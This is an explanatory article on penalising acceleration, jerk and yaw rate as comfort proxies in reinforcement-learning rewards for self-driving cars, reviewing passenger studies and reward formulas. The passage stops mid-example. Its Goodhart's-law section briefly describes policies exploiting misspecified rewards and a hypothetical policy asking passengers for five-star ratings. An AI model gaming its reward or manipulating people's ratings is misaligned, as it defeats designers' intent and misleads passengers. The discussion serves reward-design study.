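# Penalising acceleration and yaw rate as stand-ins for passenger comfort in driving rewards

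## What a comfort proxy is and why driving rewards need one

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers use it to train self-driving software, mostly in simulation. The rewards usually reflect progress towards the destination, collisions and traffic rules. Passenger comfort is harder to include because it is a feeling, which no sensor can measure. Designers therefore penalise things the vehicle can measure, chiefly acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how fast the vehicle's heading changes). These quantities are proxies for comfort, meaning measurable substitutes for something that is hard to measure.

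*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can drive without a comfort proxy. The software was trained in PufferDrive, a simulator built on street scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Its reward had simple terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, but none for comfort. The results were excellent by the usual measures, with 98.7% of vehicles reaching their goals and about 0.5% colliding. But the vehicles also broke the "aggressive" comfort limits, which come from the extremes of observed human driving, on far more than a quarter of the time steps. The worst jerk was about 46 times its limit (an overshoot of 4,513%). The breaches came mostly just before sharp turns and narrow gaps.

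The policy learned to drive harshly without any fault in the training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain that a reward based on progress that omits passenger experience may lead to high acceleration and jerk, because neither lowers the score. Suppose two drives both reach the goal, one smoothly and one with full braking followed at once by full throttle. They score the same, but the harsh drive scores higher if it arrives slightly sooner or squeezes past a parked car that the smooth one would have touched. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues made motion beyond the aggressive limits impossible, collisions rose from 0.48% to 1.65% in their best constrained version, so some of the harsh motion had been preventing crashes, at least in the simulator.

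Driving rewards often omit comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications on automated driving whose rewards do not include it.

### Policy, reward function and return

A policy is the rule that chooses the vehicle's actions. It is usually a neural network, which takes in the current situation and puts out, for example, an acceleration and a steering rate. The full record of one drive, with its positions, speeds and actions over time, is a trajectory. The reward function gives the learning system a number at each time step, and a negative reward is a penalty. A driving reward with a comfort term often has the form

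r_t = d_t − w · c_t

where d_t collects everything about progress and safety at step t, c_t is the comfort proxy and w is its weight. The PufferDrive experiment is the case w = 0.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive, and training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Many designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

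With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds ahead is weighted at 37% of its full value, and a reward a minute ahead at about 0.2%. The discount factor therefore changes the trade-off between a jolt now and an arrival later, even if the designer leaves w unchanged. Knox and colleagues note that for tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, researchers generally consider it correct not to discount. Nearly all the papers they examined use discounting anyway, because it helps deep networks learn.

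### What the vehicle measures

Longitudinal acceleration is the rate of change of velocity along the direction of travel, and lateral acceleration is the rate of change across it, both in m/s². Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³. Yaw rate is in radians per second. A simulator computes all of them from speed v and steering angle δ. In the model that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use, with time step Δt and distance L between the axles, the formulas are, leaving aside which step each value comes from:

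- yaw rate: ω = v · tan δ / L
- longitudinal acceleration: (v_now − v_before) / Δt
- lateral acceleration: v · ω
- jerk, in either direction: (a_now − a_before) / Δt

A car with 2.8 m between its axles is travelling at 10 m/s with its front wheels turned by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. It turns at 0.18 rad/s, and its lateral acceleration is 1.8 m/s². At 20 m/s with the same steering angle, the lateral acceleration is four times as large because it is proportional to the square of speed.

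On a real vehicle, an accelerometer measures the two accelerations and a gyroscope measures the yaw rate. No common sensor measures jerk directly, so the software calculates it from the difference between successive accelerations. This magnifies noise. If two readings a tenth of a second apart are each off by 0.05 m/s², the jerk can be off by 1 m/s³. Engineers smooth the signal before taking the difference, but heavier smoothing also removes more of a short jolt.

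These quantities are popular largely because they take little computation and are available at every step. Of the publications Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, six penalise strong acceleration or braking and three penalise jerk. The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises both, on the grounds that they are widely recognised indicators of ride comfort.

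### What comfort is, and why ratings cannot be the reward

Researchers have not settled on one definition of comfort. *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Horn and colleagues, 2024) collects several. Some define comfort as the absence of uneasiness and distress, while others also require something positive, such as pleasantness or confidence in the vehicle. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition that Chen Peng assembled from earlier ones in 2024. It describes comfort as a "state involving subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness", which shifts with the passenger's expectations, communication with the vehicle and the traffic around it. For reward design, comfort is the passenger's subjective ease during a ride, including bodily ease, the absence of nausea and a sense of safety.

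The 2026 interviews with 27 people over sixty found that passengers can be at ease psychologically while physically uncomfortable, so a single number for the body's motion will miss part of their state. Removing discomfort also does not by itself produce comfort. In the 2024 study, a workshop with nine specialists, participants had more words for discomfort than for comfort, and the words for comfort described a calmer and more pleasant state, not just a lack of distress. An acceleration penalty accounts only for discomfort. It registers a jolt, but its best possible value is zero, whether the passenger is content or merely not being shaken.

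Passenger ratings could serve as the reward directly, but they are few and arrive late. A twenty-minute ride at ten decisions a second contains 12,000 decisions, and a single score at the end gives the learning algorithm very little information about which ones made the ride uncomfortable. Asking more often disturbs the passenger. Knox and colleagues also warn that surveys rely on biased self-report. They suggest that a passenger's later behaviour, such as choosing the same service again, might be more informative, but that signal arrives even later than a rating.

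Ratings are also subjective, but designers may still be able to use them to check a proxy. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports that the perception of discomfort is strongly individual but rather stable over time. If so, a rating holds real information about the person who gave it. Designers still cannot train on ratings directly, because a simulated car has no passengers to give them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each policy for two billion steps of a tenth of a second, or more than six years of simulated driving. A designer could fit a statistical model to a few thousand real ratings and use it to score the simulated drives, but those scores would be another proxy.

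### Goodhart's law and four ways for a proxy to fail

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

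Passengers tend to be more comfortable on drives with less acceleration, but training a driving system to reduce acceleration can weaken that relationship. The proxy must rank drives as passengers would, though it need not match comfort in scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference under the true objective. This requirement is demanding because the ranking must hold for the drives that training eventually produces, which may be quite unlike the drives used to check it.

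Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better result. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. Such discrepancies are easy to imagine for comfort, such as a perfectly smooth ride that passes a hand's breadth from a cyclist, but how often they occur has to be measured.

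Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms.

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as comfort does, and both follow a bell curve, a drive that scores two units above average is on average only one unit more comfortable. The smoothest of a hundred recorded drives is probably comfortable, but its score may overstate its comfort because the accelerometer missed something, such as a lorry close behind.

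Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate. Gentler driving may well be more comfortable across ordinary traffic, but a parked car incurs no penalty at all. A policy pushed towards zero acceleration creeps through junctions so timidly that its passengers grow impatient or uneasy.

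Causal failure occurs when changing a measure does not produce the intended change in the goal. Attentive human drivers accelerate gently and also leave generous gaps, so gentle drives tend to be comfortable in recordings. But a system penalised for acceleration may learn to accelerate gently without leaving those gaps.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a policy that was rewarded based on star ratings and could talk to passengers might learn to ask them for five stars.

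Most driving policies cannot actively manipulate the comfort proxy, because they output only acceleration and steering and their reward contains no rating to influence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" only for a policy that does actively manipulate the proxy, so adversarial failure in that sense does not apply here. Regressional, extremal and causal failure all remain possible.

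The "cobra effect", which Manheim and Garrabrant also place under the adversarial heading, is a borderline case. It is named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them. The regulator offers an incentive, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator overlooked. A trained policy comes close to this without any intention. Its reward also includes progress, so training keeps whichever way of lowering the comfort penalty reduces progress least. If the penalty applies to the steering command and not to the resulting motion, the policy can steer modestly at high speed and still press the passenger against the door. Knox and colleagues object to calling such behaviour "reward hacking", the usual name, because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. The objection seems right for comfort penalties, where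 the remedy is to change the formula.

### Measuring an outcome or rewarding a behaviour

A driving reward can measure an outcome people want, such as arriving, or encourage a behaviour that the designer expects to produce that outcome, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, and cite the standard textbooks in support. Rewarding behaviour is known in the field as reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that it can speed up learning by giving more frequent feedback, but can also leave an agent looping endlessly at an intermediate goal.

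The reason for this advice is how policies behave under strong optimisation. If a reward gives the right weights to two real outcomes, such as fuel cost and collisions, a policy may do worse on one to do better on the other, and the drive as a whole is still better. Rewarding a behaviour that merely correlates with good driving doesn't guarantee this. For example, one published reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Some forms of shaping are mathematically safe because they leave the set of best policies unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately.

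Acceleration is hard to classify as either an outcome or a proxy. It can be treated as an outcome because the passenger feels it directly, through the seat and the inner ear. Lane position does not affect comfort as directly. A designer who penalises hard braking is therefore measuring, fairly closely, something that happens to the passenger.

Acceleration is best treated as a measurement of one part of comfort, with an error that depends on the situation. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who become afraid because the driver brakes later than they would have liked. The fear comes just before braking, while the accelerometer reads nearly zero, because the passengers cannot tell whether the driver has noticed the hazard. Experiments with passengers also show that the same deceleration can be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether the passenger has seen the reason for it.

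Yaw rate reflects what the passenger feels less directly than acceleration does. At a yaw rate of 0.2 rad/s, the lateral acceleration is 1 m/s² for a car turning into a side street at 5 m/s and 4 m/s² for a car swerving at 20 m/s. A penalty on yaw rate alone is the same for both cars at each step, so it is closer to an instruction to turn slowly than to a measure of comfort.

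## What passengers report when acceleration and jerk are varied

A designer first has to choose which quantities to penalise, and the best guide is what people report when researchers deliberately vary them. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues did this in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023), using short pushes like those a passenger feels when a car brakes, pulls away or changes lane.

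Twenty-three university staff and students sat, one at a time, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. They kept their eyes closed and their hands in their laps through 136 pushes, which came in random order and went forwards, backwards or to either side. In each push the platform accelerated one way and then equally hard the other way, so that it came to rest. Some pushes followed a sine curve and others a triangular wave. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³.

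The participants first felt an average push, which the researchers told them to call 100. They then rated every later push in proportion, so that 200 meant twice as uncomfortable. Afterwards each participant wrote down which numbers matched seven verbal labels, from "excellent" (1) to "terrible" (7), and the researchers used these matches to convert everyone's ratings to a common scale from 1 to 7.

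Discomfort rose almost linearly with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. For a typical participant, an extra 1 m/s² worsened the rating by 2.4 steps on a seven-step scale. The table gives the highest peak acceleration that participants still gave each label, for smooth pushes with a jerk of 8 m/s³. The backward column corresponds to a braking car.

| Label | Forward (m/s²) | Backward (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
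|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

People tolerated sideways motion least, probably because a seat gives less support from the side. In the model for all participants, discomfort rose about 30% more steeply with sideways acceleration than with forward acceleration. This is a reason to give sideways acceleration its own, larger weight in the reward.

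The middle of the table is more reliable than its ends. The accelerations tested ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², so the forward limits of 0.28 and 2.12 m/s² are extrapolations. The sideways limit for "excellent", 0.03 m/s², is an artefact of subtracting the same 0.25 m/s² from every forward value. The limits are also strict compared with everyday driving. De Winkel and colleagues cite a large study of ordinary drivers in which one acceleration event in a hundred exceeded 2.85 m/s², well into "terrible". De Winkel's participants could not see what was coming, and several said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable, so passengers who can see the road ahead would probably accept stronger acceleration.

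The researchers also compared the peak of each push with its root-mean-square (RMS) acceleration, which is the square root of the average squared value and reflects the whole push. Models built on the peak accounted for 75% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, and models built on RMS for 57%. This is weaker evidence for the peak than it looks, because RMS is always 71% of the peak in a perfect sine push and 58% in a triangular one, so both measures should rank pushes of the same shape identically. The gap presumably comes from the platform's actual motion or from the period used for averaging. The peak and RMS can differ far more over a twenty-minute drive, but this experiment did not test anything of that length.

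### Why sharper pushes felt slightly better

De Winkel and colleagues found that, on average, participants rated pushes with higher jerk as less uncomfortable. Engineers usually expect the opposite, because they think of jerk as the "kick" at the start of a movement. Each additional 1 m/s³ of jerk lowered the discomfort rating by about 0.05 steps. Going from 1 to 15 m/s³ therefore lowered it by 0.7 steps, roughly as much as reducing peak acceleration by 0.3 m/s². Twelve participants found the higher-jerk pushes more comfortable, six found them less comfortable, and five showed no effect.

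The likely explanation is that the sharper pushes were also shorter. For a smooth push with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J, the duration T follows from the other two:

T = 2πA / J

With a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², a push with a jerk of 8 m/s³ lasts 0.86 seconds, and one with a jerk of 15 m/s³ lasts 0.46 seconds. The second starts more abruptly but changes the passenger's speed by only about half as much. Some participants said afterwards that the sharpest pushes were too brief to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick.

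Twenty of the 23 participants found triangular pushes more comfortable than smooth ones with the same peak acceleration (A) and jerk (J). A triangular push lasts 4A / J, which is 36% shorter than the smooth push, so the shorter duration may also explain this preference.

This problem was hard to avoid because the simulator's platform could move only 0.51 m from its starting point. A smooth push of 2 m/s² with a jerk of 4 m/s³ would have carried it 3.1 m. At 2 m/s², the only smooth push that fitted within the limit had the maximum jerk of 15 m/s³. The experiment therefore left out strong acceleration with a gentle onset, as when a careful driver brakes firmly for a junction. It also left out acceleration that jumps to its full value at once. De Winkel and colleagues accept that higher jerk may still increase discomfort.

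The fitted equation is useful as a description of 136 pushes on a platform, but it would make a poor reward function because it would reward the policy for jerk. The reward would be small, but training would still favour behaviour that increased it, and the equation does not cap it at 15 m/s³. The vehicles in the PufferDrive experiment reached 46 times their jerk limit even without a reward for jerk.

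### Whether jerk matters more than acceleration

Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, cite two investigations by Hanna Bellem and colleagues as showing that jerk affects comfort even more strongly than acceleration. For the dissertation *Comfort in Automated Driving*, Bellem (2017) had 72 people rate manoeuvres in an automated car or a moving simulator. The dissertation more cautiously describes acceleration as a key variable, though not the only predictor, and recommends keeping both acceleration and jerk small.

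The experiments behind these recommendations do not separate acceleration and jerk well. In *Comfort in automated driving* (2018), a simulator study by Bellem and colleagues, 72 people compared three versions each of a lane change, an acceleration and a deceleration, but the versions differed in both acceleration and jerk. Participants preferred low values of both when speeding up. For lane changes, they preferred small accelerations and an early, noticeable start to the movement. In *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State*, a 2020 passenger study, both acceleration and jerk correlated with comfort while the vehicle was speeding up, but their effects are hard to separate because drivers who accelerate hard often do so abruptly.

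To separate them, an experiment would have to vary jerk while keeping the peak acceleration and the total change of speed the same. This is possible in a real car. Suppose the braking builds up at a constant jerk J to a deceleration A, holds there, and eases off at the same jerk. To reduce the speed by Δv, it takes

T = Δv / A + A / J

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 1.5 m/s² takes 5.2 seconds with a jerk of 1 m/s³ and 4.0 seconds with a jerk of 5 m/s³. This fivefold increase in jerk shortens the braking by less than a quarter, whereas in the Delft simulator a fivefold increase cut the duration to one fifth. Repeating the comparison at a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² would show whether jerk matters more in harder braking, and a third set of trials could vary only the duration. Half the passengers should wear a blindfold, since seeing the reason for the braking may change how a sharp onset feels.

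Until someone runs such an experiment, there is a stronger case for penalising acceleration than jerk. A modest jerk penalty is still a reasonable precaution. Without one, a policy could switch between throttle and brake ten times a second at accelerations that seem harmless, and no participant in these studies rated a ride like that.

### Published limits, and why they disagree

Designers often take a limit from the literature instead of running their own trials, but the limits they find differ widely. De Winkel and colleagues review older sources, including L. Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport and Johan Förstberg's 2000 dissertation on tilting trains. They also give the limits in ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Horn and colleagues collect more recent values for braking in automated cars.

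| Source and setting | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoberock, public transport, lengthwise | 1.08 to 1.47 probably acceptable | above 2.94 unlikely to be acceptable |
| Förstberg, trains, sideways | 0.84 (20% uncomfortable), 1.18 (50%) | 0.42 (20%), 0.6 (50%) |
| ISO 22179, cruise control, braking | 3.5 to 5 permitted, depending on speed | 2.5 to 5 permitted |
| Studies in Horn and colleagues, automated braking | peaks of 0.5 to 1.3 well received | no established limit |
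| De Winkel and colleagues, "so-so" limit | 1.23 forward, 0.98 sideways | no limit found |

The acceleration limits based on passenger reports agree fairly well across trains, cars and a simulator. Apart from the lowest recommended braking peak, they lie between about 0.8 and 1.5 m/s². The cruise-control standard allows several times as much, but it cites no passenger evidence for its numbers and applies to drivers who can brake for themselves.

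The jerk limits agree much less. Hoberock's is seven times as high as Förstberg's stricter one, and many of de Winkel and colleagues' participants hardly minded pushes with five times the jerk of Hoberock's limit. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how heavily researchers smooth the signal, since smoothing flattens short peaks. With a second combination of filters, Förstberg's thresholds changed to 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk. In a study of ordinary driving, where researchers averaged acceleration over one second before calculating jerk, the 99th percentile of jerk was only 2.6 m/s³.

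A jerk limit is therefore meaningful only together with its filter. A designer who applies the train study's limit of 0.6 m/s³ to unsmoothed simulator output sampled ten times a second will penalise almost all driving, because a change in acceleration of 0.06 m/s² between two steps already reaches the limit.

People may also be unable to feel small differences in jerk. Horn and colleagues cite an experiment in which the smallest difference people could notice averaged 0.53 m/s³. A penalty that reduces jerk from 0.4 to 0.2 m/s³ may therefore produce an improvement that no passenger would notice.

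### The ISO 2631 vibration standard

ISO 2631 is the international standard for measuring how vibration affects people, and it offers a ready-made comfort score. Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort*, set out the calculation. It begins with frequency weighting, a filter that makes oscillations count according to how strongly people react to their frequency. Separate filters apply to horizontal and vertical motion. The next step takes the RMS of the filtered acceleration a_f over the measuring time T:

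a_w = √( (1/T) ∫ a_f(t)² dt )

The last step combines the lengthwise, sideways and vertical results, each with its own factor k:

a_v = √( k_x² a_wx² + k_y² a_wy² + k_z² a_wz² )

A ride with a score below 0.315 m/s² counts as "not uncomfortable", and one above 2.0 m/s² as "extremely uncomfortable". The bands between them overlap, so a score of 0.9 m/s² is both "fairly uncomfortable" (0.5 to 1.0) and "uncomfortable" (0.8 to 1.6).

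Averaging over the whole ride can hide a short, unpleasant event. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds during an otherwise perfectly smooth ten-minute trip. Before filtering, the RMS acceleration is 3 × √(2/600), or 0.17 m/s². The trip counts as "not uncomfortable", although de Winkel's participants would have called the braking terrible.

De Winkel and colleagues tested the standard on single pushes, so that long quiet stretches could not lower the score, but it still predicted discomfort ratings poorly. For a typical participant, the filtered RMS accounted for only 24% of the variation in ratings, and for a quarter of participants it accounted for 1% or less. By their calculation, the standard predicts that discomfort rises with frequency over the range they tested, but the ratings fell. The filter also weakened the correlation with peak acceleration, the best single predictor,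 to 0.49.

Another part of the same standard, which deals with shocks, did much better. It estimates how the spine responds to a jolt, raises each peak of that response to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root, so the largest jolt dominates. This score accounted for 61% of the variation, and a model of how the inner ear and brain sense motion accounted for 64%. Both follow peak acceleration closely, which probably explains most of their success. The researchers' own equation accounted for 75%, but it had an advantage because it included the direction of the push and they had fitted it to these same ratings.

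The vibration method is still useful despite its poor result. It is mainly meant to assess sustained vibration, such as the shaking of a car on a rough surface, whereas the Delft pushes were single events. But a driving policy has little influence over the road surface, and its choices mostly produce slower pushes along and across the car. Asua and colleagues recorded three drivers in two cars on a 26-kilometre route near Bilbao and found that lengthwise and sideways acceleration contributed much more to discomfort than vertical acceleration did. A designer can use the ISO score to check whether a finished ride shakes its passengers, but should not rely on it to judge how the car brakes and turns.

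### How passengers judge whole braking manoeuvres

Real braking lasts several seconds, and passengers can usually see why it happens. Horn and colleagues studied it with 36 people in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a closed test track. The passengers experienced three braking profiles:

- **One-step:** the deceleration builds at a jerk of 0.6 m/s³ to a peak of 1.0 m/s².
- **Gentle two-step:** it builds at 1.0 m/s³ to 0.5 m/s², stays there for two seconds, then builds at 0.3 m/s³ to a peak of 1.0 m/s².
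- **Firm two-step:** it begins in the same way, but the second stage builds at 0.6 m/s³ to a peak of 1.5 m/s².

The researchers took the two-step pattern from a professional chauffeur, who let the car coast for about two seconds before braking. Each passenger experienced all three profiles on the approach to two bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. They made the trips once while watching the road and once while playing a game on a phone.

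Passengers rated the profiles almost equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, every profile averaged above 6 in every situation, and the differences between profiles narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Scores so close to the top of the scale left little room for a real difference to appear. Passengers rated braking at the stop sign slightly higher than the other situations, at 6.6 compared with 6.3 to 6.4.

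When Horn and colleagues asked passengers to rank the profiles instead, more differences emerged. They ranked the gentle two-step profile first most often, and significantly more often than the firm one, both with and without the game. Its lead over the one-step profile was too small to rule out chance. In interviews, passengers called the gentle profile calm, and some called the firm one jerky or risky. Several preferred the quicker one-step braking at the stop sign because the junction was empty and they wanted to get going again. This preference appeared only in the interviews, and the ratings showed no significant interaction between profile and situation.

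These rankings are a small test of possible penalties. A penalty on peak jerk would favour the one-step profile, because its jerk stays at 0.6 m/s³ while both two-step profiles reach 1.0. The passengers did not share that preference. A penalty on peak acceleration would rank the one-step and gentle profiles equally and the firm one last, which is close to the passengers' ranking. The comparison again favours acceleration over jerk, at least when the designer looks only at peaks, but it can't settle the matter because the firm profile had both a higher peak acceleration and a sharper second stage than the gentle one.

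In an earlier German project, Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues (2015, *How the driver wants to be driven*) recorded 40 people driving in a fixed simulator. The drivers stopped in phases, alternately braking and rolling, which is harder to account for with an acceleration penalty. At one traffic light they began to brake an average of 148 m before the line. The team planned to build such patterns into automated braking and try it on a test track with 20 people in a BMW i3, who would press a lever further the more uncomfortable they felt.

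Horn and colleagues summarise the track results that Scherer's team published in 2016. Passengers preferred a linear braking profile with a peak deceleration of 1.35 m/s² to a human-like one with a peak of 0.81 m/s². They felt that the human-like profile began braking too soon. A penalty on peak deceleration would favour the human-like profile, so a policy trained with a heavy penalty would learn the one that passengers liked less.

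The cause is uncertain. Horn and colleagues point out that the two profiles differed in shape as well as in peak, so passengers may have disliked the changing phases rather than the gentleness. The original drivers had also sat in a simulator without braking forces, so they may have braked differently than they would on a road. Scherer's team still recommended decelerations no harder than 1.0 m/s². The safest reading is that gentler braking stops improving comfort at some point, and that starting to brake noticeably too early can be unpleasant even when the forces are small.

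Bellem and colleagues also found that passengers rejected braking that copied a manual driver and preferred two artificial profiles. Imitating ordinary drivers is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring comfort, although the chauffeur's pattern did well in Horn's study. People may tolerate harsher braking when they are driving because they know when it is coming, whereas a chauffeur's passenger does not.

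### Yaw rate and other recent evidence

There is much less evidence on yaw rate, and apparently no comfort experiment has varied it while holding lateral acceleration constant. The nearest substitute is a statistical analysis by Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*. In a moving simulator, 24 people experienced three automated driving styles on a copy of a British road and rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 sections. The researchers took the highest value of eight quantities on each section except a roundabout and entered all eight into one regression.

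Lateral acceleration had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation lowered comfort by 0.93 points when the other quantities stayed the same. The same increase in yaw acceleration, the rate of change of yaw rate, lowered comfort by 0.57 points, but in yaw rate itself it raised comfort by 0.37 points. Taken literally, this would mean that penalising yaw rate makes rides less comfortable.

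A more likely explanation is that passengers preferred the lower speed. Lateral acceleration is speed times yaw rate, so at the same lateral acceleration, a car with a higher yaw rate is taking a tighter turn more slowly. At 1.5 m/s², for example, a car turning at 0.3 rad/s is travelling at 5 m/s, and one turning at 0.1 rad/s is travelling at 15 m/s. The regression did include speed, but only the highest on each section, which may not be the speed in the bend. Peng and colleagues suggest a different reason for a related result, that larger changes of heading went with more comfort. They think passengers like a car that cuts corners slightly, as human drivers do.

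Lateral jerk was so strongly correlated with yaw acceleration (0.92) that the researchers left it out of the analysis, so the discomfort they attribute to yaw acceleration could equally come from lateral jerk. Higher longitudinal jerk was associated with slightly more comfort, as in the Delft experiment. Longitudinal acceleration had no detectable effect, probably because the route contained no sudden braking. The eight quantities together explained only 11% of the variation in comfort. Adding differences between participants and between driving styles raised this to 47%.

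Two other studies from 2025 suggest where some of the unexplained variation comes from. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* compares passengers who went through the same manoeuvre but disagreed about whether it was comfortable. In turns, those who reported discomfort had swayed more, with greater sideways acceleration and roll of the body. The car's own acceleration was the same for both passengers, so any penalty on it would also have been the same. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, 32 people rated their comfort continuously, and the researchers predicted the ratings from the vehicle's motion and the skin's electrical response together. The researchers set out to vary how risky the ride felt, so their results reveal little about how the body responds to acceleration alone.

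Yaw rate would not be hard to test directly. A car could take a bend of 17 m radius at 5 m/s and one of 150 m radius at 15 m/s. Lateral acceleration would be about 1.5 m/s² in both, but the yaw rate would be about three times higher in the tighter bend. Passengers could rate both bends blindfolded, so that the view and apparent speed would not influence them. If the ratings matched, a separate yaw-rate penalty would have no basis in bodily comfort. For now, there is good evidence for penalising lateral acceleration to make bends comfortable, but none that penalising yaw rate as well would help.

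## How the formula of the penalty changes the driving it favours

Similar-looking formulas for penalising acceleration can favour opposite ways of driving. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established standard for the comfort term in driving rewards. Besides penalties on acceleration and jerk, two of the publications they reviewed penalise hard braking specifically, two penalise large steering angles and two penalise counter-steering. They warn that penalising hard braking may conflict with safety.

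### Formulas in published rewards

The crudest penalty is a fixed amount. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 at every 0.1 s step in which the acceleration is not zero. Light braking is therefore penalised as much per step as an emergency stop. Two other rewards in their survey subtract a fixed amount for a lane change, 0.01 in one and 0.25 in the other, however smoothly the car moves across. A fourth, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), instead subtracts half the square of the steering angle, in radians, every 0.1 s.

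Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add up three ratios, each of which compares a quantity with its maximum:

r = −(1/3) · ( a / a_max + θ̇ / (v · κ_max) + j / (a_max / Δt) )

Here a is acceleration, j is jerk, v is speed and Δt is the time step. The maximum acceleration a_max is 8 m/s², and the maximum curvature κ_max is 0.3 per metre, a turning radius of 3.3 m. They call θ̇ the steering rate, but the middle ratio makes sense only if θ̇ is the yaw rate, because speed times curvature is a yaw rate.

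Other designers penalise changes in the controls. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) penalises the absolute change in acceleration and in front-wheel angle from one step to the next. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained one policy for passengers who ask for speed and another for those who ask for comfort. Only the comfort policy was trained with a jerk penalty, equal to the square of the jerk.

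The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* divides acceleration and jerk by their maximum values, then takes the square root of acceleration and the fourth root of jerk instead of squaring them. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses the same reward to study whole traffic streams, although it was written for one junction.

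Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, reward the very quantities that others penalise. They trained a single policy in the CARLA driving simulator that takes the passenger's priorities as an input. Two of the four priorities are aggressiveness and comfort, with these rewards at each step of 0.1 s:

aggressiveness = 0.1·|a_long| + 0.1·|a_lat| + 0.3·|yaw rate| − 0.2·|Δa_long|

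comfort = 1.2 − 0.1·|Δsteering| − 0.05·|Δthrottle| − 0.3·|Δv| − 0.3·|Δa_long| − 0.03·|jerk|

The symbol Δ means the change since the previous step. Strong acceleration and fast turning count as sporty driving, and changes in the motion and the controls count as discomfort.

The comfort formula still penalises acceleration, because the change in speed over one step is the acceleration times 0.1 s. If jerk is the change in acceleration divided by 0.1 s, the last two terms are the same quantity with the same weight, so the formula also penalises longitudinal jerk twice. No term penalises the sideways force in a steady bend.

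The policy nevertheless cornered gently when comfort had all the weight. In a right turn at a T-junction, lateral acceleration was 0.9 m/s², compared with a peak of 4.2 m/s² when aggressiveness had all the weight. The cornering was probably gentle because the policy averaged only about 2 m/s under the comfort setting. The constant of 1.2 may have contributed to the slow pace, since the policy receives it at every step and a longer drive has more steps. However, separate rewards for progress encourage faster driving.

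### Two ways to stop at the same line

A single stop shows how much the formula matters. A car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, 98 m from a stop line. It can brake at once at 1 m/s² for 14 seconds, or cruise for 6 seconds and then brake at 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, for 2 seconds. Either way, it stops exactly at the line.

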